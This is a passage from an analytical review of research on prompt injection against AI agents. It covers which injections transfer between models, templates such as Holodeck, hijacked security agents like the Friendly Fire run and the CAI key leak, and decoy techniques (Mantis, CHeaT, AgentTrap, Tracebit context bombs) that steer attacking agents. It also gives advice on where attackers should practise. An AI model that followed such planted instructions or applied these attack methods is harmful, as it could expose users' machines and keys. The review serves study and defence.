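| GPT-5 (80) | – | 73.8 | 90.0 | 81.2 | 78.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (104) | 56.7 | – | 77.9 | 68.3 | 72.1 | 76.9 |
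| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (128) | 56.2 | 63.3 | – | 69.5 | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (171) | 38.0 | 41.5 | 52.0 | – | 67.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (192) | 32.8 | 39.1 | 47.9 | 59.9 | – | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (273) | 26.0 | 29.3 | 39.2 | 47.6 | 53.5 | – |
| All 630 injections | 13 | 17 | 20 | 27 | 30 | 43 |

On average, attacks that worked on GPT-5 transferred to other models 82.5% of the time, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. For any two models, the difference between the two directions comes entirely from how many attacks worked on each. The same 71 injections worked on both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, making up 89% of GPT-5's 80 failures and 26% of DeepSeek-R1's 273. Because both percentages count the same overlap, the model with fewer failures always appears to be the better source of transferable attacks.

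Comparing the overlap with chance gives a fairer measure of what the two models share. If their failures were unrelated, about 35 injections would have worked on both, half the actual number. Some of the excess comes from the design of the pages. The agents fell for buttons much more often than links, and buttons accounted for 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures and 191 of DeepSeek-R1's 273. If half of the injections used buttons, as the alternating design suggests, the expected overlap rises to about 47. The remaining excess may reflect a shared response to the wording, or tasks that were easy to attack for some other reason.

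A model need not be well defended to be a good source of attacks that transfer to other models. Injections that succeeded against Llama 4 Maverick transferred about 70% of the time, although the model completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks even when it wasn't under attack. It may have avoided many planted buttons because it got lost. Korgul and colleagues connect high transfer with robustness, but the number of failed injections matters here, whatever made them fail.

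### Choosing a model to practise on

The choice of source still matters to someone attacking a particular model, who can compare sources by reading down that model's column. Of all 630 injections, 20% worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, compared with 39% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 and 90% of those that worked on GPT-5. Success on a model that is hard to attack is stronger evidence that an injection will work on another, but screening on such a model also rejects many useful attacks. Screening on GPT-5 would discard 202 of the 273 injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

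None of the attacks in TRAP were developed on a particular model, so it can only show the value of screening a fixed set of attacks. The Arena is closer to real attack development and also gives an idea of the effort involved. Participants made about 200 attempts for each success on Opus 4.5, compared with about 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian concludes that an attacker who breaks the most robust model will probably be able to break the others. This is reasonable for an attacker with several attacks that work on the most robust model, but a single such attack still failed between 19% and 56% of the time, depending on the target.

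An attacker who knows which model the target runs should practise on that model rather than a substitute. Developing attacks on a robust model is worth the extra effort when the target's model is unknown or when the targets run many different models. Attacks developed on a weak model take little effort and often work well enough against other weak models, but they hardly ever work on the strongest.

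This is a problem for anyone who relies on open-weight models for practice, since those models were generally among the more vulnerable in the Arena. Practising on a robust closed model means sending its provider hundreds of hostile texts, which the provider may notice. Defenders who want to plant text for intruders could ask the provider for permission, an option criminals don't have. But criminals are more likely to know the target.

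### Templates with a wide reach

Even if most attacks are specific to one model, a few that work on almost every model could support Lohn's claim. Dziemian and colleagues looked for such attacks with a program that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and linked successful attacks whose lists were very similar. Five of the resulting groups covered at least three scenarios. The largest contains 63 near-copies of one template, called Holodeck, which worked across 21 scenarios and 9 models. The template describes the agent's surroundings as a simulation and includes a fake control panel, so the agent treats the planted instruction as an order from whoever runs the simulation.

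The 63 successful attacks cover at most a third of the 189 possible pairings of 21 scenarios with 9 models, so they don't show that the template works on every model in every scenario. The count also excludes every attempt in which the template failed. Across the competition, attempts that presented the task as a simulation, game or fiction succeeded 3.7% of the time, slightly above the overall average of 3.2%. That category includes clumsier attempts by other people, so the template may have done better.

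One participant wrote all 63 attacks, and each of the next three groups also came from a single person. The organisers add that participants may have reused templates they already knew. This makes the groups a poor guide to which attacks are most effective, since a good template that nobody tried would be missing. It matters less for judging whether rival models share a weakness, because Lohn is concerned with an attacker who finds one template and reuses it on many systems.

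The 2025 competition produced similar groups. Its most versatile example is a template into which a dishonest user can insert almost any harmful request. It worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on two models from other developers, Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. The template was much more reliable than most attacks, but it worked best on one developer's family of models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also notes that most attacks were closely tailored to one scenario and model.

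Models' weaknesses overlap more in tactics than in exact wording. The Arena's organisers used a language model to label every attempt, then reduced the labels to 27 strategies. Planting text that imitates the agent's own reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. It ranked in the top three strategies against each of OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and the open-weight models. Imitating the markers that separate parts of a prompt worked particularly well on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both tactics disguise where text comes from, which fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models judge the source of text largely by its style.

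However, other preferences differed between families, and the tactics that worked on programming agents were mostly different from those that worked on agents with everyday tools. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped with the analysis. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the widely successful templates as only "potentially" exploiting shared weaknesses in how models follow instructions.

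### Do more capable models resist better?

More capable models were slightly more robust in the Arena, whereas they would be the hardest to hijack if every model had the same flaw and only intelligence offset it. The organisers compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31. Squaring this gives about 0.1, so capability would account for about a tenth of the variation between models, and with only 13 models even that could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on the questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

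The 2025 competition also found little connection between robustness and capability, size or release date. GPT-4.5 was about ten times larger than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack. Within a family, more capable models can be more robust. In the Arena, attack success rates fell from 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. A developer's methods therefore seem to matter more than general ability. The gap between developers has not closed with newer models. Schneier on Security quotes success rates within 15 attempts ranging from 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

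Ten of the 13 models in the Arena ran without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate thoughts before acting. This might have made them easier to attack, but the evidence is inconsistent. Extended reasoning reduced the share of transferred attacks that worked on Kimi K2 from 35% to 30%, and it also helped Opus 4.5 on the programming tasks. For the later Opus 4.8, however, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 31.5% with extended reasoning and 17.8% without it, in a test without additional safeguards. On Opus 5 it made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model in the Arena, was one of the three that used extended reasoning. Using it for all the models could therefore change their ranking, but would not necessarily lower all the rates.

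### How much of "the same ways" survives

Participants found successful attacks on every model, including one that they could break in only about a third of the scenarios. This clearly supports a weaker version of Lohn's claim, that all the models are open to some planted instructions. The results contradict the strongest version, that one trick controls every system. Even the best template worked on a limited set of models and scenarios, and many attacks on Qwen had no effect on any closed model.

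There is good evidence that most attacks that work on the strongest models also work on weaker ones, while weaker models have many additional flaws. Agents from different developers also react similarly to some changes in the attack. In a controlled comparison on one email task, Korgul and colleagues changed only whether the prompt injection used a button or a link. Buttons succeeded 46%, 66% and 46% of the time on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, while links succeeded 6%, 9% and 6% of the time. This suggests that the models have a common way of failing, though they fail at different rates.

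If that is right, an agent's vulnerability depends more on which model runs it than on whether it works for an attacker or a defender. An agent that runs on a weak model is exposed to attacks developed on almost any other model, while one that runs on a strong model is exposed mainly to attacks developed on that model or its close relatives. If the best commercial models refuse intruders' requests, the intruders may have to use open-weight models, which would make their agents easier to manipulate than those of a well-equipped defender. But all these tests used agents doing ordinary work such as email, shopping and programming, and an agent told to break into a network may react differently to text that tries to stop it.

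## Experiments that hijack security agents working for defenders

Security agents read hostile text more often than agents that handle email or shopping, because their job is to examine material that an attacker may have written, such as suspicious programs, unfamiliar code, logs, reported emails and replies from unknown servers. They often need permission to run commands, for example to check whether a suspected flaw in code is real. The machines they work on may also hold passwords or keys for other systems.

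### Friendly Fire

Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf turned security agents against their own users in an attack called Friendly Fire. The attack is part of *Double Agents* (2026), published by the AI Now Institute, an independent research institute that doubts many of the AI industry's claims about security. Milanov and Khlaaf added misleading text and a harmful program to a copy of geopy, an open-source Python library for looking up map coordinates, then asked two programming agents to test its security. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, run with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, run with GPT-5.5. Both were in autonomous modes, in which a classifier decides which commands can run without the user's approval. Both agents ran the harmful program on the machine that hosted them.

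Milanov and Khlaaf developed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models. One attack controlled agents from two rival companies during security work, which supports Lohn's claim in a setting that matters for defence. But three of the four models come from Anthropic, and the AI Now Institute gives no success rate, saying only that the researchers repeated the attack "numerous times, with success". The transfer is also less surprising because attacks on the most robust model in the Arena often worked on the others.

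In some runs, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 noticed that the added files didn't belong or didn't match, but ran the program anyway. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained prompt injections, neither found any. Claude Code had earlier stopped a much blunter attack, in which a library's own maintainer told agents to delete code.

Milanov and Khlaaf ended the experiment once the program ran, without trying to gain further privileges or reach other machines. The Hacker News (2026) knew of no criminal use of the attack and noted that users had to switch the autonomous modes on. For Claude Code, that requirement lasted only a few weeks. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the autonomous mode has been the default since mid-August.

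### Whether to restrict these agents or do without them

The AI Now Institute concludes that AI agents are "not fit for purpose in safety-critical and national security domains". It advises against letting any agent read untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems, or if people use its output for security decisions. The last condition would rule out even a model that only sorts alerts.

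AI Now doesn't think human approval solves the problem, because people who approve many requests stop paying attention. Anthropic shares this worry and found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests. This figure suggests that a user who approves by habit would seldom be wrong and so would have little reason to stop, but it doesn't prove carelessness on its own, since most requests are presumably harmless.

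In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees that a new model won't fix the weakness but rejects AI Now's conclusion. He blames a common setup that gives one process untrusted data, the ability to run commands and access to sensitive systems. An agent could still review code if these were separated, for instance on a disposable machine that holds no keys. AI Now had already argued that isolation can fail too, citing two flaws in Claude Code's own sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain its commands. Those flaws are a reason not to rely on isolation alone, but with isolation in place an attacker would need a second flaw as well as a successful injection.

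Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had responded to ITPro by the time it published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*, but Anthropic did answer a similar report in August. The security researcher Johann Rehberger asked Claude Code, running Opus 5, to summarise a web page, and got it to run his code in up to 80% of attempts. Constantin reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was working as designed. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic also said that the autonomous mode is a convenience with a best-effort classifier, and that real protection has to come from isolating the agent and controlling its network traffic. Anthropic and AI Now agree, then, that the classifier will miss some attacks. But if users have to set up the protection themselves and the risky mode is the default, many probably won't know that they need to.

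The merit of AI Now's advice also depends on what defenders would lose by following it. Milanov and Khlaaf consider AI's benefits to attackers unproven, and on that view the risk of using defensive agents looks unnecessary. However, ITPro also reports that an OpenAI model has found thousands of vulnerabilities in Linux's kernel, the core of the operating system. If defenders give up such tools and intruders don't, the intruders may find those flaws first. Restricting the use of agents is therefore easier to justify than a general ban, though a power station with little to gain from an agent might reasonably do without one.

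### Agents that test other people's servers

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) attacked an agent that probes systems for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. Either a company testing its own servers or an intruder attacking someone else's might use it. The agent runs on CAI, an open-source framework from Alias Robotics, the company where Mayoral-Vilches works.

The researchers set up a web server that returned hostile text and told the agent to test the server. They wrote 14 versions of the text in seven categories and tried each version ten times. Without protection, the agent followed the planted instructions in 128 of 140 attempts (91.4%), after about 20 seconds on average. The rate ranged from 70% to 100% across categories. Every version worked at least once, which the study also reports as a 100% success rate. In one demonstration, the agent sent its own machine's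 settings, including an access key, to the server. In another, the researchers stopped the agent just before it would have given the server's owner control of the agent's machine.

As one would expect from the role confusion experiments, the attack worked even though the framework had already labelled the server's replies as data.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning then added four layers of protection:

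- a disposable container in which the agent runs its commands
- a filter on what the agent receives from the web
- a block on saving certain suspicious scripts
- checks on the agent's inputs and on the commands it is about to run

With these guardrails, none of the 140 attempts succeeded, and the average delay was about 12 milliseconds. This is encouraging, but the same researchers wrote the attacks and the protections, and one filter looks for a phrase from their own attack texts. There were also only 14 distinct attacks. Suppose that 19% of similar new attacks would get through. The chance of blocking 14 in a row would still be

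(1 − 0.19)¹⁴ ≈ 0.05

so the result cannot rule out a failure rate of almost one in five at the usual 95% level. An attacker who studied the filters would probably do better still. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning themselves call the protections fragile, since each new ability that a model gains may open a way around them.

They also argue that the economics strongly favour attackers, because one technique can hit thousands of installations while defenders must block every technique. "Attacker" here means whoever writes the planted text, which could benefit a company whose server an intruder's agent is targeting as well as a criminal whose server a security firm's agent is targeting. The experiment did not depend on who had started the agent, so the advantage goes to the side that controls what the agent reads.

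### Controlled tests on logs and malware

The demonstrations so far show that an attack can work, but give little evidence of how much the planted text alone is responsible. Three controlled studies provide better evidence. In Pandey and Bhujang's study, GPT-4o mini labelled log entries, summarised them and recommended a response. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) added a false story to malicious Windows files, presenting each one as part of a legitimate security product, without changing what the file did. In *When Binaries Talk Back*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) compiled pairs of harmless programs that passed the same behaviour checks. One program in each pair contained text meant to make the model propose an unsafe action.

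All three tested warning the model that the material was untrusted, or presenting it as data separate from the instructions. For the log tasks, the table gives the type of attack that worked best without this warning.

| Task | The attack succeeds if the model | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label logs (Pandey and Bhujang) | calls a malicious entry benign | 68% | 15% |
| Summarise logs (Pandey and Bhujang) | hides or plays down the attack | 96% | 75% |
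| Recommend a response (Pandey and Bhujang) | advises against acting | 39% | 37% |
| Judge files, Gemini 2.5 Pro (Choi and colleagues) | calls a malicious file benign | 83% | 43% |
| Analyse programs, two models (Santos-Grueiro) | proposes the unsafe action | 88% | 38% |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the tasks. The warning helped in every row, but four of the five attacks still succeeded more than a third of the time.

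Some of Pandey and Bhujang's other defences did better on summaries. Removing suspicious phrases from the log before it reached the model cut the success rate to 27%, and restricting the model to fixed forms of output cut it to 38%. But the label attack succeeded 33% of the time with restricted output, more often than with the warning alone. Across all tasks and attacks, the average success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with restricted output. These averages include attacks that hardly ever worked. An attacker who chose the best attack for each task would have averaged 68% with no defence and 30% with restricted output.

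When the hijack succeeded, the summary rarely called the attack harmless. It usually left the attack out or described it mildly, so a check that looked only for a wrong verdict would miss nearly all of these summaries. The study used artificial logs and a single old model, so its percentages may not hold for newer models. Such results date quickly. A simulator that Pandey and Bhujang built from earlier research predicted that blunt orders to ignore previous instructions would get 92% of malicious entries labelled benign, but the real figure was zero.

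Choi and colleagues tested newer models and found large differences between them. They started with 35 malicious files that Gemini 2.5 Pro had identified correctly. In the main test, the false story made Gemini call 30 of them benign, although blunt commands had changed none of its verdicts to benign. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never called a file benign, but they rated 25 and 15 of the files, respectively, as less than malicious, which could move a file down an analyst's queue. The story may not explain all of these lower ratings, because the files were chosen based on Gemini's original verdicts, and GPT-5.5 Pro rated nine files merely suspicious with or without the story.

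Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the most vulnerable model in the Arena, so a defender's choice of model seems to matter in both settings. The content of the lie also mattered. The story got only 16 benign verdicts from Gemini on 40 malicious Linux files, which resembled security software less closely, and it had almost no effect on the other two models.

Santos-Grueiro's paired programs give the clearest evidence that planted text causes models to propose unsafe actions. The models proposed the unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases with the planted text and in none of the 40 without it. Presenting the program's contents as data reduced the unsafe proposals to 15. A separate program that checked each proposed action blocked all 15 and allowed all 40 legitimate requests. In a later test with real analysis tools, the models made no unsafe proposals, so the first result may overstate the danger in ordinary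 use.

The study also found that planted text can mislead without containing instructions. Several tools may display the same text, which can then look like independent confirmation. A rule that counted each display separately accepted 23 of 40 false claims about what a program could do. When the rule counted text from one source only once, it accepted no false claims and still accepted all 40 true ones.

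### Comparison with having no agent

All these success rates apply only when someone has planted hostile text. If one malicious file in a hundred contained a story that worked 83% of the time, the analyser would miss about 0.8% of the files it would otherwise have caught, compared with about 41% if half of them contained one. Researchers have found text aimed at AI analysers in real malware, but isolated finds don't show how common it is.

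Fooling a model that only gives verdicts may leave the defender no worse off if nobody would have read the alert anyway. The harm is greater if the model calls an alert harmless and an analyst who would have read it skips it. In Choi and colleagues' study, the same changes to the Windows files also misled Microsoft's conventional antivirus program, Windows Defender, which missed 10 of the 39 files it had previously detected. Windows Defender cannot understand the story, but the changes disrupted the file features it checks.

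In Friendly Fire, the agent created the danger by running the harmful program. Nothing in the geopy library would have run it, as The Hacker News notes, so a company that installed the library without review would have been safe from this attack. A human reviewer might also have run the program, but Milanov and Khlaaf did not test human reviewers. However, an attacker who can alter a library can often put harmful code in the library itself. A company that installs such a library without review is at risk, and an agent that catches the code would protect it.

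## Experiments that use planted text to stop attacking agents

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning showed that a server can take over an agent testing it, but they did not measure how well this would protect the server from an intruder's agent. Other researchers have measured such protection by letting agents attack test systems with and without planted text and counting the successful attacks.

### Mantis: decoys that answer back

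*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) introduced Mantis, a program that runs decoy services beside a computer's real ones. One decoy is a file server that lets anyone log in, and another is a login page with an obvious SQL injection flaw. The decoys behave like ordinary services until a visitor breaks into one. Mantis then adds an instruction to the decoy's reply. A person watching the screen would not see the instruction, but the agent's model receives it with the rest of the text.

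Sending the planted text only after the agent exploits a fake flaw has two advantages. Legitimate users have no reason to exploit the flaw, so they should rarely receive the text. The agent is also easier to steer once it has made some progress. Pasquini and colleagues found that an instruction worked better if it looked like the next step of the attack than if it bluntly told the model to ignore its orders. Pandey and Bhujang later found a similar pattern in their log tests.

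Defenders can use the instruction to trap the agent in a "tarpit", a fake file system in which every folder leads to more folders with promising names. They can also use it to strike back, by getting the agent to run a command that gives them control of the intruder's own machine. A company that struck back this way outside a laboratory could break the law.

Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis against three attacking agents on three practice machines with deliberate flaws. The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and additional tests used GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The main tests covered 45 combinations of agent, model, machine, decoy and aim, with ten runs of each. Without Mantis, the agents broke into the machines in 134 of 150 runs. With Mantis, they succeeded in less than 3% of runs, and the defender achieved the chosen aim in about 95%.

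These results directly support Lohn's claim that defenders can use the weakness to control an attacker's agent. In the counterstrike, the agent took an action that the defender had chosen and that harmed the agent's own operator. The defender also didn't need to know which model the intruder used, because Mantis drew its wording from the same general pool for every model.

All three machines were very easy targets, taking fewer than six actions on average to break into. Pasquini and colleagues argue that this made the test harder for Mantis, since a quick attacker may finish before it meets a decoy. Their argument is reasonable, because Mantis mostly failed when an agent gave up on the decoy and tried the real flaw instead. But tests on easy machines can't show what would happen in a long attack on a large network. The researchers also tried two harder machines, but the agent failed every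 time even without Mantis, so those runs can't measure how well Mantis protects a machine.

The tarpit has a similar limitation. No agent tried to leave it, but each run ended after at most 30 rounds. The money it wasted depended on the program around the model. One agent included its recent results in every new prompt, so long lists of fake folders became expensive. Another cut off text beyond a fixed length, so it cost its operator very little.

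### CHeaT: false information instead of orders

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) took a broader approach. Its tool, CHeaT, hides misleading text in the files, logs, web pages and greetings that an intruder's agent is likely to read. The paper describes six strategies, divided into 15 techniques. Only one technique requires prompt injection, and 11 rely on false information.

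| Strategy | Example | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mislead the agent's perception | A false record that the owner has repaired all known flaws | The agent gives up |
| Divert its attention | A wrong version number for a program | It tries attacks that cannot work |
| Set lures made for AI | A password that models copy differently from people | The defender learns that the intruder is an AI |
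| Overload or confuse the model | Many false leads, or files that refer to one another in a circle | It loses track or repeats itself |
| Change the agent's role | Text that sets off a safety refusal | It stops the attack |
| Get it to run code | A script that appears to help the attack | It raises an alarm or exposes its own machine |

The researchers first tested the effect of a single planted item on an attacking agent. They wrote 249 texts and put each in 17 kinds of places, such as file names and web pages, which gave 4,233 items. Three agents, using four models, read them. On average, the items succeeded between 55% of the time, with GPT-4o, and 68%, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, false information counted as successful if the agent copied it into its notes. An agent can note a false version number and still find another way in, so these rates probably overstate the protection.

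The second test measured protection more directly. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues had one agent, PentestGPT with GPT-4o, attack each of 11 practice machines three times with planted items and three times without. It never broke into a machine that contained planted items, so the study reported a 100% success rate for the defence. Without them, it broke in on 14 of 33 runs. The agent failed every time on four of the machines even without planted items, so the evidence of protection comes from the other seven. The difference on those seven is still far too large to be due to chance.

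Presenting the planted text as a prompt injection made most of the techniques less effective, because the model or its provider often recognised the manipulation. False information was harder to spot. This is useful for defenders, but a human intruder might believe the same false information, as with ordinary decoys. Some of the traps, such as the passwords that models misread, depend on how models work. Only a comparison with people could show whether the others exploit a weakness specific to AI.

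### AgentTrap: asking the intruder for a key

*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) uses a language model to write a decoy's replies during the attack, so that the decoy can react to what the agent does, which fixed decoys cannot. The decoy is a page on a real website that ordinary visitors would have no reason to open. It shows only slight signs of a flaw at first, then stronger ones if the agent keeps probing. Eventually the page asks for an API key, the code that identifies a customer to a model provider, as if this were needed to complete the attack. If the agent complies, it gives the defender its operator's key.

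The researchers tested eight publicly available penetration-testing agents, each with two models and three runs per model. The website had a genuine flaw as well as the decoy. Two of the eight agents disclosed their keys, in 9 of the 48 runs. Agents exploited the genuine flaw in 95.8% of runs without a defence and in 79.2% of runs with AgentTrap.

That fall amounts to eight runs, six of which involved the two agents that gave up keys. The other agents were nearly as successful as before. Judging from the totals, in at least two runs an agent gave up its key and still broke into the real target. AgentTrap did capture more keys than simpler decoys. A version that asked for the key after a fixed number of interactions captured five, and a decoy with one unchanging reply captured none.

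Three of the eight agents resisted because their models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, identified the request as an attempt to steal a credential and refused it. Another agent, Strix, runs its attack tools in a sandbox that cannot reach the key, so it could not have handed the key over even if the decoy had fooled its model.

The two agents that failed were PentestAgent and CAI, the framework that Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning had attacked. Both used DeepSeek models. The lighter model, V4-Flash, gave up the key in all six of its runs with these agents, and the stronger V4-Pro did so in three of six. This fits the idea that stronger models are harder to deceive, but there were very few runs. Three other agents used the same two DeepSeek models and never gave up a key, so the program around the model evidently matters a great deal. Its effect is not always the expected one, since CAI failed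 even though it told its model to check replies for malicious content. No agent ran on both Claude and DeepSeek models, so the test cannot show how much of Claude's apparent advantage came from the agents that used it.

AgentTrap's results look much weaker than those of Mantis two years earlier. The tests differ too much to compare directly, because handing over a credential is more obviously suspicious than following what looks like the next step of an attack. But AgentTrap's results do suggest that the near-total control Mantis achieved in 2024 doesn't reliably predict how well planted text works on current agents.

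### Setting off a model's guardrails

A defender can also use an agent's safety training against it. If a model refuses to discuss a subject, text about that subject may make it stop whatever it is doing. *Context Bombs* (2026), by Tracebit, a security firm that sells decoys, describes a July test of such text, which the firm calls a "context bomb". Ayzenshteyn and colleagues had included refusal triggers among the 15 techniques they tested the previous year, although Tracebit believed that nobody had used a context bomb for defence before.

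Tracebit built a test account on Amazon's cloud service (AWS) with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths. Each agent started with a low-privilege login and had to explore the account and do as much as it could without destroying anything. In the defended version, Tracebit added one decoy password containing the planted text. Reading the decoy also sent an alert to the defender.

Tracebit mostly avoided text about hacking, because an agent that finds the decoy has already shown that it will hack. Text about dangerous biology worked best on the Western models, while text about subjects that are politically sensitive in China worked best on the Chinese models, which Tracebit reached through Chinese providers. The company ran 152 attacks with five models. The results it highlights measure administrator access, which means full control of the account, for some models and the completion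 of any attack path for others.

| Model | What the agent achieved | No decoy | Decoy with planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any attack path | 90% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Any attack path | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Any attack path | 80% | 22% |
| All five | Administrator access | 57% | 5% |
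| All five | Any attack path | 91% | 15% |

The zeros are uncertain because each model had only about 15 runs in each condition, if Tracebit divided the runs evenly. That is too few to rule out a failure rate of almost one in five. The overall effect is still large.

The cause is harder to identify because the undefended account contained no decoys. The difference could have come from the planted text, the decoy itself, or both. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026), the company's announcement of the results, mentions an earlier test in which warning an agent about possible deception made the worst outcomes less likely. The agents in the July test received no such warning, but one that recognised the decoy might still have become more cautious. Testing an identical decoy without the planted text would have separated the two effects.

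Some runs may also have ended because the provider's service blocked the content, rather than because the model refused. This happened in Tracebit's example of a run with DeepSeek's model. An intruder who ran the same open-weight model on private machines would avoid the provider's filter, though the model might still refuse because of its training. Opus was also a special case because Anthropic had given Tracebit an exemption to use it for hacking tests, though other guardrails evidently stayed in place.

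All five models shared the weakness of having guardrails that a defender could trigger, but the best subject for triggering them was not the same for every model. A company can therefore choose subjects that are unlikely to stop its own agents if they read the decoy by accident.

Finding text that works takes more effort than choosing a forbidden subject. A model may refuse a short prompt but carry on when the same words appear after tens of thousands of tokens of other material. Tracebit tried many candidates on agents in a small simulated account and used only the best in the full test. Adding wording typical of prompt injections often helped. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues had seen the same effect with their refusal triggers. In one set of tests on GPT-4o, such wording raised the triggers' success rate from 33% to 71%, although it weakened most of the other techniques they tried.

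### Models without guardrails

In August, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in *Prompt Injections for Defense* that the method "only works against agents that have guardrails". He expects more attackers to use models without guardrails as running models locally becomes more common. One of his readers replied that such models might be even easier to subvert, because a defender could get them to reveal their secrets.

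In September, Tracebit tested planted text against the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B and "abliterated" versions of it, which had been modified to remove the tendency to refuse. *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* reports that a new planted text stopped both the original and its abliterated counterpart without relying on a refusal. Across 82 attacks, the abliterated versions gained administrator access in 2.3% of runs, compared with 20.5% for the original.

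Those percentages correspond to one success in 43 runs and eight in 39. They suggest removing the refusals damaged the model's ability to carry out an attack, which would make Schneier's prediction less worrying. But the original model was fairly small and usually failed anyway, and an intruder might remove the refusals from a stronger model with less damage.

In October, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reported a larger test of nine techniques, tried separately and all together, in 773 runs with seven models. Tracebit now uses "context bomb" for a much wider range of traps. Some are false documents, some lead the agent into pointless work such as cracking a series of encrypted files, and one tries to make the agent reveal its access and intentions. None of the nine relies on making a model refuse. Tracebit also corrected the main flaw in the July design by putting ordinary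 decoys in the undefended account, so the difference between the two conditions shows what the new traps added.

Each agent had two hours to reach any of nine objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining more privileges. Agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs without the traps and in 13 of 70 runs with all nine traps in place, an 81% drop in the share of runs with any success. The average number of objectives reached per run fell by 91%, from 2.48 to 0.23. *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) gives the 91% figure as the reduction in attack success, but the 81% figure matters more to a company with one important secret.

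With the combined traps, four of the seven models (Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Cyber) reached no objective in 40 runs. GLM succeeded in two of ten runs, Opus in three of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in eight of ten. Astra completed 1.1 objectives per run, down from 2.4, and took 81 minutes instead of nine. The average cost of its runs rose from $5.55 to $21.77.

The most effective trap for the four weakest models was a fake report by a security tester, which described the real targets as decoys. On its own, it cut successful runs from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Some agents treated the report as true and stopped early, leaving real weaknesses untouched. Other traps only caused delay; the encrypted files raised GLM's average time to its first objective from four minutes to 31, but it reached that objective in all ten runs.

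### What the delay is worth

Delaying an attack achieves very little unless the defender responds in time. Five minutes into the attack, agents had reached an objective in 41 of 71 runs without the traps and in none of the 70 runs with all of them. Since the ordinary decoys send alerts, the delay could give security staff time to remove the intruder.

The added cost is even less of an obstacle. For the six models with complete records, the cost of each objective rose 23-fold, but only from $1.33 to $31.10. Tracebit puts more value on keeping agents away from their targets, because some attackers have plenty of time and money and can run many attempts at once. At Opus's rate of three successes in ten, an intruder who made four independent attempts would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts on the same account would not be fully independent, since the first might alert the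 owner, but an intruder could spread them over several companies.

Tracebit excluded runs that ended in a refusal, a block by the provider or a technical failure. This suits a test of deception, because counting refusals would have made the traps look more effective than they were. But the results therefore don't show how often a model would have refused to attack. And if the traps made refusals or failures more common, the remaining runs would not be a fair comparison with the undefended ones.

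The company has a commercial interest in the results and acknowledges that it is "naturally biased". It designed the account, the traps and the scoring, has added the July method to its product, and is adding the October techniques. University researchers also found, in their work on CHeaT, that false information could stop attacking agents, so the general effect is believable. The precise figures are less certain because they come from one artificial account, with about ten runs for each model and technique.

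### Attackers who know about the traps

The October techniques address Schneier's objection in principle, since a false report can still mislead a model without guardrails. They don't address another reader's objection on his site, that attackers will notice that their agents have stopped, then read the logs and filter out the cause. Pasquini and colleagues conceded in 2024 that intruders could filter known triggers or tell their agents to avoid known decoys. They expected this to bring a human back into the attack, which would at least make it slower and more expensive.

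Intruders can easily filter out a planted text if they know its exact wording. Tracebit has published its July texts for other defenders to use, but intruders can copy them into a filter just as quickly, and that filter would remove almost nothing that an agent needs. Defenders can change the wording, but each new version needs testing because most of Tracebit's candidates failed in realistic conditions.

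Recognising traps in general is much harder. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave PentestGPT several ways to detect the items they had planted and tested each on a mix of traps and harmless material. The results below are for GPT-4o.

| Attacker's precaution | Traps that still worked | Harmless items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | – |
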